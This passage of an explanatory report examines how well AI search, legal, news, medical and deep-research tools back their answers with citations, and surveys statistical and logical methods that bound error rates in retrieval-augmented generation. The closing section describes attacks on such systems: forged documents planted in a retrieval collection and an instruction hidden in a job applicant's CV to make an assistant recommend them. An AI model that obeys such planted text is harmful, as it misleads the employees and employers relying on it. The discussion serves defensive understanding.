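|---|---|---|---|
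| An invented case | Catches it | Has no entry for it | Impossible |
| *Luther v. Locke* as the work of Judge Wilgarten | Misses it | Probably misses it | Catches it |
| *Robers* cited for the opposite of its ruling | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| *Arturo D.*, an overruled case, presented as good law with a link to *Lopez*, which overruled it | Misses it | Catches it if the lawyer looks up *Arturo D.* | Catches it |
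| The *Casey* test with a link to *Reynolds* | Misses it | Catches it if the lawyer looks up *Casey* | Can miss it |

In the last two rows, a lawyer who ran the citator only on the linked case would find nothing wrong. The overruled case appears in the text of the answer or inside the linked decision, so the lawyer has to notice it and look it up separately. Software could automatically run the citator on every case named in the answer and in the passages it uses.

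A citator's warning also needs interpretation. Westlaw's red flag means a case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the one the lawyer cares about. A tool that ignored the flags would repeat bad law, but discarding every flagged case would also remove some good authorities.

Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's AI tool state a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing that case. They suspect that the software wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any case that the citator had red-flagged. One answer about the powers of courts included an exception with no citation. The wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, in a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue. A lawyer who checked every citation in the answer would have found none for the exception, the claim most likely to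 be wrong.

These checks also cannot find a source that the tool left out. One question in the Vals AI test asked how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. The reference answer was Colorado, Maryland and New York, with a note that Colorado was about to repeal its rule. None of the legal tools identified Colorado, and a lawyer could have checked every citation they gave without discovering the omission.

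## Do AI search and medical answers match the sources they cite?

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, draw on the open web, whereas legal research tools search databases that publishers maintain. In a test of these overviews by the AI start-up Oumi for the New York Times, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common of the 5,380 sources cited, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. An overview can therefore be wrong because a source is bad, even if the system finds relevant pages and summarizes them accurately.

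### Google's AI Overviews

Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and repeated the test in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. For each search, Oumi's software saved the overview and the passages it linked to. A judge model checked whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's detector, HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim.

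| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the links didn't fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Both correct and fully supported (first row × the rest of the second) | 54% | 40% |

Oumi's own figure for the last cell is 39% of the overviews it could assess. Oumi also found that the cited passages supported only 67% of individual claims.

Accuracy and support can move in opposite directions because Oumi measured them on different parts of the text. An overview was correct if it got the fact in the question right, but fully supported only if the links backed every claim in it. One question asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Suppose an overview gave the right year, 1986, with a good link, then added two sentences about the house that no linked passage backed. It would count as correct but not fully supported. A newer model that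 adds more detail could therefore answer more questions correctly but score worse on support. The newer model may also have learned more facts in training, and so get the year right even when the search returns poor pages. Oumi's figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

The actual overview gave 1987, and its sources included a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that contradicted each other. In another case, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but reported no record of his induction. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. If the question was only about his age, Oumi's method would count that overview as correct.

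Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. It said it prefers a fact-checked version with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. That largely answers the complaint about wrong reference answers, but not the one about resembling real searches, because the fact-checked version contains the same kind of question. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so they are harder than a typical search.

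For the same reason, the 9% error rate is a poor basis for estimating how many wrong answers Google gives, and nobody outside Google knows the rate on ordinary searches. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) estimates 616 million wrong answers a day by assuming that overviews appear on half of Google's five trillion yearly searches and are wrong 9% of the time.

The figures for support have other weaknesses. A person checked HallOumi's verdicts on 25 correct overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. These percentages must refer to individual claims, since 3% of 25 overviews is less than one. The check was small given that the main finding depends on this detector and that other detectors have raised many false alarms on real answers. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the test with the same detector, because Oumi hadn't released HallOumi++.

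Oumi also doesn't know what text Google gives Gemini. It assumed Gemini received the linked passages with their page titles and addresses. If Gemini reads whole pages, Oumi could count a claim as unsupported even though a reader could find the support by scrolling a few paragraphs below the linked passage. If Gemini uses pages that Google doesn't list, readers can't check those sources.

Oumi sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, so it benefits from a finding that Google's answers need checking. The rise from 37% to 56% is probably more reliable than either figure alone, because a detector that is too strict should have been too strict in both rounds. The rise could still be misleading if Google changed what it gives the model or how it chooses links between rounds.

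### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) used journalists instead of judge models to grade answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 news questions drawn from ones their audiences had asked. They graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on accuracy, sourcing and three other criteria.

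| Assistant | Significant sourcing issue | Significant issue of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers. Here too, sourcing quality didn't match accuracy. Gemini's sourcing was at least three times as bad as the others', but its facts were about as accurate.

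The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". The journalists found that 54% of Gemini's answers used phrases like "according to CBC News" while linking to other outlets or to nothing, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. The EBU suspects that the instruction prompted these claims. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, since 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page.

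Some inaccurate answers were out of date, like the staff assistant's answer from the old leave policy. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. When a Dutch broadcaster asked about the pope, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. In a different kind of error, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't.

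Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant issues with those quotes. In one answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented two quotes and reworded a third. Software that copies quoted words from a stored document, as Anthropic's citation feature does, would prevent this error.

The BBC ran a similar test in December 2024, in which 51% of answers had a significant issue. In the BBC's part of the new study, the share fell to 37%. Chance is unlikely to explain this drop, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The smaller fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of three assistants, which may have hidden some of the improvement. The assistants declined to answer less often than before, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions in the new study,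 a total that includes questions added by single broadcasters.

Like Oumi, the broadcasters have a stake in the results. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, and the EBU notes that CBC/Radio-Canada is among the companies suing OpenAI over copyright. Their journalists are well placed to recognise a misquoted article, but they may judge errors about their own employer harshly.

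A 2026 test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, was more favourable to chatbots. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia and gave them to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that AI summaries above search results did worse. The test measured recognition of false premises, so it can't show whether citations have improved since the EBU study.

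### Medical citations

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested whether medical answers match their citations. Their software, SourceCheckup, generates typical medical questions, splits each answer into statements and checks every statement against the sources the answer cites. They ran it on seven models with 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors' independent assessments supported the software's results.

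Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answers. Not all of these models searched the web, so the results for GPT-4o with web search are the most relevant to RAG. About 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one of these. GPT-4o is an old model now, and current models may do better.

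An earlier round of the project distinguished links that don't work from links that don't support the claim. Stanford's HAI institute reported in a summary that four of five models often gave web addresses that didn't exist. The fifth model, which searched the web before answering, didn't have this problem. But as with the legal tools, a real link can still fail to support the answer.

### Clinical search tools

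OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, answers more than a million questions a day from US physicians. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) compared it with Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, the chat version of Google search. They used 268 questions from recent Cochrane reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question and are a common standard for evidence. A judge model split each answer into individual claims and compared them with the review.

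| Tool | Answers with at least one fact that contradicts the review | Average share of the review's conclusions covered |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 56.3% | 37% |
| AI Mode | 59% | 38% |
| OpenEvidence | 50.8% | 54% |

All three tools could have found the reviews online, so missing evidence is an unlikely explanation. These figures measure whether the answers were correct according to the reviews, not whether the tools' citations supported those answers.

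The contradiction rates are also sensitive to small grading errors, because one contradiction is enough to fail an answer. Suppose an answer contains 20 facts that all agree with the review, and the judge wrongly marks 3% of such facts as contradictions. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it fails the answer is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%

The 3% is invented, but even people found the grading hard. Two doctors gave the same label to only 69% of the facts in a test sample, and the judge agreed with them about as often. The comparison between tools is therefore more reliable than the claim that half of OpenEvidence's answers contradict the evidence.

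Physicians preferred OpenEvidence to general models in a June 2026 test that Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. The test used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, lightly reworded to protect privacy. For each question, physicians in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate.

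These preferences don't provide an error rate, because both answers in a pair could be dangerous or both could be fine. OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 39 points, on the quality of its sources, but in the main analysis the physicians saw the answers without citations. A smaller group who did see citations gave broadly similar ratings. The median comparison took about two minutes, which leaves little time to open the sources.

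OpenEvidence sent out the survey, but the researchers who analysed the results have no ties to the company. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the test. Feng and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, in which 12 physicians at one institution graded answers to questions that users had asked a workplace version of ChatGPT. Each tool did better on questions from its own users, which may reflect real specialisation or just a choice of questions that favoured that tool.

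In *Promise or Precaution*, a small 2026 study, 11 clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for advice on ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate. This is compatible with the 50.8% above, because an "almost entirely" accurate answer can still contain a contradiction. Searches from the United States matched treatment guidelines better than searches from elsewhere, so a doctor in Kenya may get an answer that its source fully supports but that doesn't suit local practice.

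### Deep research agents

Deep research agents search the web many times and write long reports with citations. Measured citation quality varies widely between tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 study, summarises two such tests. In one, with 100 PhD-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94% of those from Claude with search. In the other, with 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

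*DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit that included contested questions, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%. It also found that 97.5% of the statements in Perplexity's deep research reports lacked support from the sources the reports listed. These results don't conflict, because the first is a share of citations and the second is a share of statements. None of these numbers works as a general error rate, because the questions and definitions differ so much. Even if the cited pages supported 94% of claims, a report with 100 cited claims would contain about six unsupported ones, and the reader wouldn't know which they were.

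An agent can run many searches and still combine the evidence incorrectly. Jung and colleagues gave several agents the Cochrane questions twice, the second time blocking access to the reviews and to most pages that repeated their conclusions. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 on a combined measure of correctness and coverage. OpenAI's o3-deep-research fell from 0.51 to 0.34 with the reviews blocked, so much of its success came from finding a conclusion that experts had already written. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.41 under the same block. The reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers.

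The researchers also read 20 logs of agents at work. In 18, the agent misused the evidence, for example by overstating its certainty or inventing the size of a treatment's effect. The agent failed to find or choose the right sources in only six. Better search alone would therefore have left errors in most of these answers.

### Which mismatches could injure someone

In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, the testers couldn't verify 10% to 20% of claims from the citations. These included both true and false claims. One report correctly gave the price of a company takeover as $35 billion but cited a web page that had apparently never existed, which wastes some of the reader's time. Another gave the reader a false date. It claimed that the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the official page it cited gave 3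 November.

In health, the second kind of error can cause injury. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that misleading health advice in AI Overviews put people at risk of harm. Oumi's error rate can't measure this risk, because a wrong opening year for a museum and a wrong drug dose would each count as one wrong answer. The agents in Jung and colleagues' study often got the direction of a treatment's effect wrong, which could lead a patient to take a harmful treatment or give up one that works.

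A support score can rank a more dangerous answer above a safer one. For example, someone who takes a blood thinner might ask whether ibuprofen is a good choice for a headache.

| Answer | Linked page | Support score | Risk to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid it unless your doctor agrees, because the combination can cause serious bleeding." | A general page about headaches that doesn't mention blood thinners | Fails | Low |
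| "Yes, ibuprofen relieves headaches." | A page that says so | Passes | High |

The second answer is dangerous because of what it leaves out, and a claim-by-claim check can't find a missing warning. A measure of coverage can, but the finding that OpenEvidence left out nearly half of the reviews' conclusions on average doesn't distinguish missing warnings from missing details about how the researchers ran their trials.

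*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and what they plan to do. The source linked in the second ibuprofen answer exists and supports the claim, but it is inadequate for a reader who takes a blood thinner. Software would need information about the blood thinner to judge this, and many people won't think to mention their other medicines when they ask about a headache.

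## Can statistics or logic guarantee a low error rate?

A measured error rate describes answers that somebody has already checked. A company whose employees use an AI assistant would rather have a guarantee about future answers. Statistical methods can provide one if future questions resemble those already checked. Logical checks don't need a sample of checked answers, but they require the company's policies to be written as exact rules.

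### Deleting claims below a threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a method now known as conformal filtering. It doesn't correct false claims. It deletes doubtful ones until few answers still contain a false claim. The company first needs a calibration set, which here consists of past questions, the system's answers and a true-or-false label for every claim. The method then works as follows:

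1. Software splits each calibration answer into claims.
2. A scorer gives each claim a number, with higher numbers for claims that seem more likely to be true.
3. For each answer, the software finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. Only claims that score above a threshold stay, so this is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
4. The software sorts these thresholds from smallest to largest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of calibration answers and α is the error rate that the company accepts.
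5. When a new question arrives, the software splits and scores the answer in the same way and deletes every claim that doesn't score above the chosen threshold.

Suppose the parental-leave answer from the section on measurement is in the calibration set. The scores and labels below are invented.

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| You get 16 weeks of paid leave | 0.93 | True |
| You need one year of service | 0.88 | True |
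| You must apply eight weeks in advance | 0.70 | False |
| You must apply in writing | 0.61 | True |
| Your pension contributions continue | 0.42 | False |

This answer needs a threshold of 0.70, which also removes the true claim about applying in writing. With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the software uses the 90th smallest threshold. If that threshold is 0.85, the software keeps only the claims in a new answer that score above 0.85.

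The new answer also needs some threshold, although nobody knows what it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the chosen threshold, which then removes every false claim. This gives the guarantee:

P(all remaining claims are factual) ≥ 1 − α

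The 90% refers to whole answers, not to the share of claims in an answer that are true. The proof holds regardless of how good the language model or the scorer is. A poor scorer gives high scores to false claims, which raises the threshold and deletes more text. The proof does assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and later questions together wouldn't change their joint distribution.

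The size of the calibration set limits how strict the guarantee can be. With 99 answers and α = 0.005, the formula selects the 100th smallest of 99 thresholds, which does not exist, so the software would have to delete everything. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 labelled answers. The probability is also an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. For one set of 99, the true rate could easily be three percentage points above or below 90%.

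The guarantee also depends on how the labellers interpreted "factual". If they only checked claims against the retrieved passages, it covers whether the passages support the claims, not whether the claims are correct.

### How much of the answer is left

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 without retrieval. It raised the share of answers with no false claims from 30% to 80% for biographies and from 78% to 93% for Natural Questions, while keeping most of the claims.

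Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, adapted the method to RAG under the name Conformal-RAG. It scores a claim c in the answer to question x as

score(c) = the largest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) over the retrieved documents d

where sim measures how close two texts' vectors are, and negative scores become zero. A claim scores well if some document resembles both the question and the claim. This is cheap to calculate, but like other similarity scores it hardly separates a right number from a wrong one, so the threshold may have to delete both.

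The deletions can be severe. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, used a similar score in an agentic system that could search up to three times. They took 60 questions from each of three test sets and randomly split them 100 times, using half for calibration and half for testing. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna with a 95% target.

| Test set | Answers fully supported before filtering | Questions with any answer left | Remaining answers fully supported |
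|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81% | 36% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 65% | 17% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 51% | 96% |

On 100 questions from Natural Questions, the unfiltered system gave about 65 fully supported answers and 35 with at least one unsupported claim. The filter blanked about 33 of the answers with unsupported claims, but also about 50 of the fully supported ones. This left about 15 supported answers and two unsupported ones.

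Only 89% of the remaining answers were fully supported, but this doesn't contradict the 95% target. A blank answer contains no false claim, so it counts as a success:

0.83 + 0.17 × 0.89 = 0.98

A system could meet a 90% guarantee by leaving 80% of its answers blank and getting half of the others wrong. A buyer should therefore ask how many answers are not blank and how many of those are right, because the guarantee doesn't cover either figure.

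A larger calibration set might reduce the losses. With 30 calibration answers, a 95% target selects the highest of the 30 thresholds, so one false claim with a high score can set the threshold for every answer. A looser target also reduces the losses. At 80%, the system still answered 79% of the Natural Questions, and 78% of those answers were fully supported. GPT-6 Luna labelled its own claims in this test, so the true rates of support may be lower. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports an earlier test with two older models and a fixed search routine. At the 95% target, 10% to 51% of the answers in that test still had some text left.

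Better search alone wouldn't fix this. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumed perfect retrieval, giving the model enough reference material to answer every question, but strict targets still produced many empty answers. The paper also checked whether the text left after filtering was enough to answer the question, because a filter can leave only true but useless claims, such as "The company has a parental leave policy."

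A small entailment model, which estimates whether a text supports a claim, performed as well as or better than language-model scorers while using less than a hundredth of the computation. Larger scorers weren't reliably better. In one comparison, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion.

*CiteGuard* gives a weaker guarantee but deletes fewer claims. It limits the share of unsupported claims among those it accepts, instead of requiring most answers to have none. On Natural Questions and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it cut that share from about 30% to below 10% and kept 86% to 92% of the supported claims. But if 10% of accepted claims are unsupported, an answer with ten claims will contain one unsupported claim on average.

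### When new questions differ from the calibration set

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show why exchangeability matters. Their method selects passages that support a claim and is meant to include at least one good passage 90% of the time. When they took calibration and test claims from FEVER in the dataset's original order, it did so for only 83.3% of claims. When they shuffled the claims first, the average rose to 88.6%. The original order probably kept claims about related Wikipedia pages together, so the calibration claims weren't typical of the test claims. When they calibrated on FEVER and tested on another dataset, VitaminC, the rate fell to 77.9%.

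The same can happen to the staff assistant if its questions, documents or language model change after calibration.

To test a change of model, Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from smaller open models. The share of clean answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was largest on mathematics problems. Some entailment scorers still met the target, but not with every model, and they deleted many more true claims. A company that changes its model should therefore recalibrate the filter, even if the new model is better on average.

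The researchers also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. GPT-5 nano wrote these, and the researchers kept only those it rated as ones it could have produced itself. The share of clean answers dropped sharply. The researchers deliberately made the answers worse after calibration, so the drop isn't a flaw in the proof. But it shows that the guarantee offers no protection if a system starts to make more errors, or more convincing ones.

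Adding enough of these falsehoods to the calibration answers brought the rate back up to the target, but it also left many more answers empty. This method works only if the company knows roughly how many convincing errors to expect. When the calibration set contained too few of them, the rate stayed well below the target.

The practical remedy is to label a sample of recent answers and recalculate the threshold. Labelling takes time, although the calculation takes almost none, and the guarantee may not hold between a change and the next calibration. An attacker who plants documents in the collection can also break exchangeability on purpose, which requires different bounds.

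### A good average can hide a bad topic

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all questions. If 5% of questions are unusual, a filter can meet a 90% target by giving clean answers to 92% of routine questions but only 52% of unusual ones.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, measured such differences using texts that Gemma-3 12B wrote on eight topics without retrieval. With one threshold for all topics and a target of 80%, the average rate was almost exactly 80%, but the rate was 65% for artworks and 88% for films.

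The simplest fix is to calibrate each topic separately, but this requires enough labelled answers for every topic and a reliable way to sort new questions by topic. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, calibrate across predefined groups and improve the claim scores so that the filter deletes fewer true claims. Their method can give a weaker guarantee for a question when a strict one would delete too much.

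Rubashevskii and colleagues use part of the calibration data to train a small network that predicts from a question's vector how strict the threshold should be, so they don't need predefined groups. They use the rest of the data to set the final threshold, which preserves the average guarantee. The rates for all eight topics were between 78% and 81%. However, the results varied more from one random split to the next, and the filter still removed about 81% of the true claims, almost the same as before.

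*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li) also adjusts the threshold to the question, but its method returns a set of possible answers. None of these methods can give an exact guarantee for each individual question, because that is impossible with a limited number of examples unless strong assumptions are made about the data.

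### A ceiling on average risk

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, leave the answers as they are and calculate a ceiling on their average risk. "Risk" here means a score from 0 to 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It doesn't include the severity of harm, as the ISO/IEC definition does. The ceiling is the smaller of two terms:

ceiling = min{ h⁻¹(ln(1/δ)/n; R), B⁻¹(δ/e; n, R) }

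Here R is the average risk on n calibration questions, δ is the accepted chance that the ceiling is too low, and e is about 2.718. Suppose a company checks 1,000 answers, finds an average risk of 5% and sets δ to 0.05.

The first term uses a function that measures how far an observed rate a is from a possible true rate b:

h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The first term is the rate b above 5% at which this distance equals ln(20)/1,000, or about 0.0030. Since h(0.05, 0.0687) is about 0.0030, b is about 6.9%.

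The second term uses the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of errors in 1,000 independent answers. The ceiling is about 6.6%, the true error rate at which 50 or fewer errors would occur with probability 0.05/e, or about 1.8%. If every answer is either right or wrong, a standard binomial limit without the e would give about 6.3%. Including the e makes the bound valid for partial scores as well.

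The company can now state with 95% confidence that the average risk is at most 6.6% for questions like those in the calibration set. Kang and colleagues' definitions make clear that their formula concerns the average, although as printed it could be mistaken for a guarantee about a single answer.

The ceilings also depend on how answers are scored. In their experiments, Kang and colleagues mostly measured how much an answer's wording overlapped with a reference text, so those ceilings don't apply to factual errors. When the system produced several candidate answers, they counted only the best one. Generating more candidates could therefore lower the measured risk without helping a user who can't tell which one is best. A company would need its own score, such as the share of answers that a qualified person marked as wrong.

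C-RAG can also search for settings, such as the number of retrieved passages, that keep the risk below a chosen level. A developer who tries 20 settings and reports only the best result is likely to pick one that did well partly by luck. C-RAG corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence for each setting. The simplest version of the correction divides δ by the number of settings, so each of the 20 would have to pass at 0.0025 instead of 0.05.

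Another formula allows for a limited change in the questions. It measures the change as a Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the share of unusual questions rises from 5% to 13% and nothing else changes, the distance is about 0.1. The ceiling in the example above would then be about 29%. The formula is so cautious that the ceiling is about 18% even with no change, so the shift adds roughly 11 points. A company also has to know the distance in advance, which it usually can't.

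Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval probably lowers the ceiling, but under assumptions far from current systems. Their model has a single attention layer and treats each example as one token. The theorem assumes that the retriever distinguishes relevant from irrelevant examples better than chance and with limited variation, that the model predicts better than chance, and that the collection is large enough. Even then, with ten retrieved examples, the uncertainty from retrieval alone can be 16 percentage points. An example counts as relevant if it has the same meaning as the question, and the proof doesn't cover relevant documents that are false or outdated. The proof therefore can't establish that adding retrieval makes a particular product safer.

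### Guarantees for a set of answers or for the search

*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) guarantees, up to a chosen error rate, that a set of answers contains a correct one. It divides that error rate between the retriever and the generator. For example, a total of 10% might be split into 4% for the retriever and 6% for the generator.

1. Calibration sets a threshold for passages, so that the selected passages include the relevant one for at least 96% of questions.
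2. The language model writes 30 answers for each selected passage. Software groups answers with the same meaning and treats the size of a group as a measure of confidence. A second threshold keeps enough groups to include a correct answer at least 94% of the time when the relevant passage is present.
3. The software combines the answers from all the selected passages.

The final set can lack a correct answer only if at least one of the two thresholds fails, so this happens at most 4% + 6% = 10% of the time. A program searches for the way to divide the 10% between the thresholds that produces the smallest sets, which made the sets 16.2% smaller on average. The staff assistant might return "12 weeks or 16 weeks", and the employee would still have to find out which is right.

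The guarantee assumes that the relevant passage is among the top results and that at least one of the 30 answers is correct. Li and colleagues tested only questions that met both conditions, so their results leave out the cases where search fails completely. They also counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3. An answer of "12 weeks" would count as correct when the reference answer is "16 weeks", because they share one of their two words and the overlap is 0.5.

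Other methods cover only the retrieved text. Chakraborty and colleagues used a calibrated threshold to keep a chosen share of the relevant snippets. The threshold met targets from 60% to 95% on two collections, even though the calibration and test questions were about different topics. One fixed similarity cut-off kept 76% on average, and the share typically varied by 20 percentage points between questions. Even with a 90% target, though, the missing 10% of relevant snippets may include the only one that answers a question.

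The calibration can also leave out the worst search failures. Geissler and colleagues set a threshold that should have accepted at least one passage for about 90% of questions. The rate was 91% on Natural Questions but only 76% and 61% on two sets of financial questions. They calculated the threshold only from correct passages that reached the top ten, which left out the retriever's frequent misses on the financial questions. They suggest checking this rate before relying on the guarantee.

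Even good evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Jenkins and Cardei's full method returns two sets of passages, one that supports a claim and one that contradicts it. One claim in their data is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 and another version gives 40,627, so the method returns the first as support and the second as contradiction, but neither set establishes which number is right.

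The researchers also tried the method in a small working RAG system, which produced 194 claims. The search found no supporting passage for 176 of them, partly because many claims were remarks about missing information. The guarantee doesn't apply to these 176 claims, but the method still labelled more than half of them as supported. It didn't abstain on any of the 142 claims for which the search had found no evidence either way. A user who saw only the label "supported" couldn't tell that the guarantee didn't apply.

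### Proving an answer from rules

A logical check tests whether a single answer follows from a set of rules. Amazon offers this as Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. The software turns a document, such as a leave policy, into rules in formal logic, which the customer can review and edit. When the customer's AI assistant answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into formal logic too. A solver, a program that searches for logical contradictions, then checks the answer against the rules.

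An invented leave policy might become two rules:

service ≥ 12 months → leave = 16 weeks

service < 12 months → leave = 0 weeks

An employee writes, "I've worked here for eight months. How much leave do I get?" and the assistant answers "16 weeks." The solver searches for a situation in which the rules hold, the employee has worked there for eight months and the leave is 16 weeks. There isn't one, so the solver has disproved the answer. If the assistant had answered "none", the solver would search for a situation in which the rules hold and the employee has worked there for eight months, but the answer is false. There isn't one, so the solver would have proved the answer.

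The solver may also find that the rules don't determine whether the answer is correct. With only the first rule, an employee with eight months of service could have any amount of leave. The policy might state only, "Employees get 16 weeks after one year of service." Most readers would take this to exclude newer employees, but that doesn't strictly follow. Whoever reviews the rules has to decide whether to add the second rule, and the verdict on the assistant's answer depends on that decision.

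Unlike a statistical guarantee, this kind of check applies to a single answer, needs no calibration set and works just as well for unusual questions. It can also catch an answer that combines the British and German leave policies, which a check of separate words and numbers could miss. But the proof covers only the translated rules and the translated answer. Mistakes made before the proof can make it worthless, as these invented cases show.

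| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The document is out of date | The rules come from the old policy | The solver proves "12 weeks" |
| A rule is wrong | "After one year" becomes "more than 12 months" | The solver rejects a right answer for someone with exactly 12 months |
| The question is misread | In December, "I joined in April" becomes 20 months instead of eight | The solver proves "16 weeks" for someone who gets none |
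| The rules conflict | The company loads both leave policies | The solver can prove any answer for someone whom both policies cover |

The last result follows from ordinary logic. If the rules set leave at both 12 and 16 weeks, no situation satisfies them all, so the solver can't find one in which the answer is false. Software therefore has to check the rules for contradictions before it relies on a proof.

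Some texts are hard to turn into rules. "Employees must give reasonable notice" has no exact threshold, and a summary of a court decision depends on interpretation. Logical checks are therefore better suited to leave entitlements or refund conditions than to most legal research.

A language model does the translating, so the company still needs people to check a sample of translations to find out how often the model makes mistakes.

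## What if the retrieved documents are hostile, harmful or confidential?

Accuracy tests normally use harmless questions and untampered documents that every user may read. In everyday use, a RAG system retrieves text written by other people, some of whom may want it to fail. Someone could forge a leave policy that grants 30 weeks and upload it to the staff assistant's collection. A job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV for the assistant to recommend them. An employee could innocently ask about pay and see a colleague's salary because the collection also contains payroll files.

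The statistical bounds in the previous section don't cover these cases, because an attacker can choose questions and documents unlike the ones already checked.

### False documents planted to change an answer

A forged policy, like the old leave policy, leads to an answer that is supported but incorrect. But a forger can word the document so that the retriever finds it and the model relies on it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted material can persist across queries and sessions, so one upload can mislead everyone who asks.

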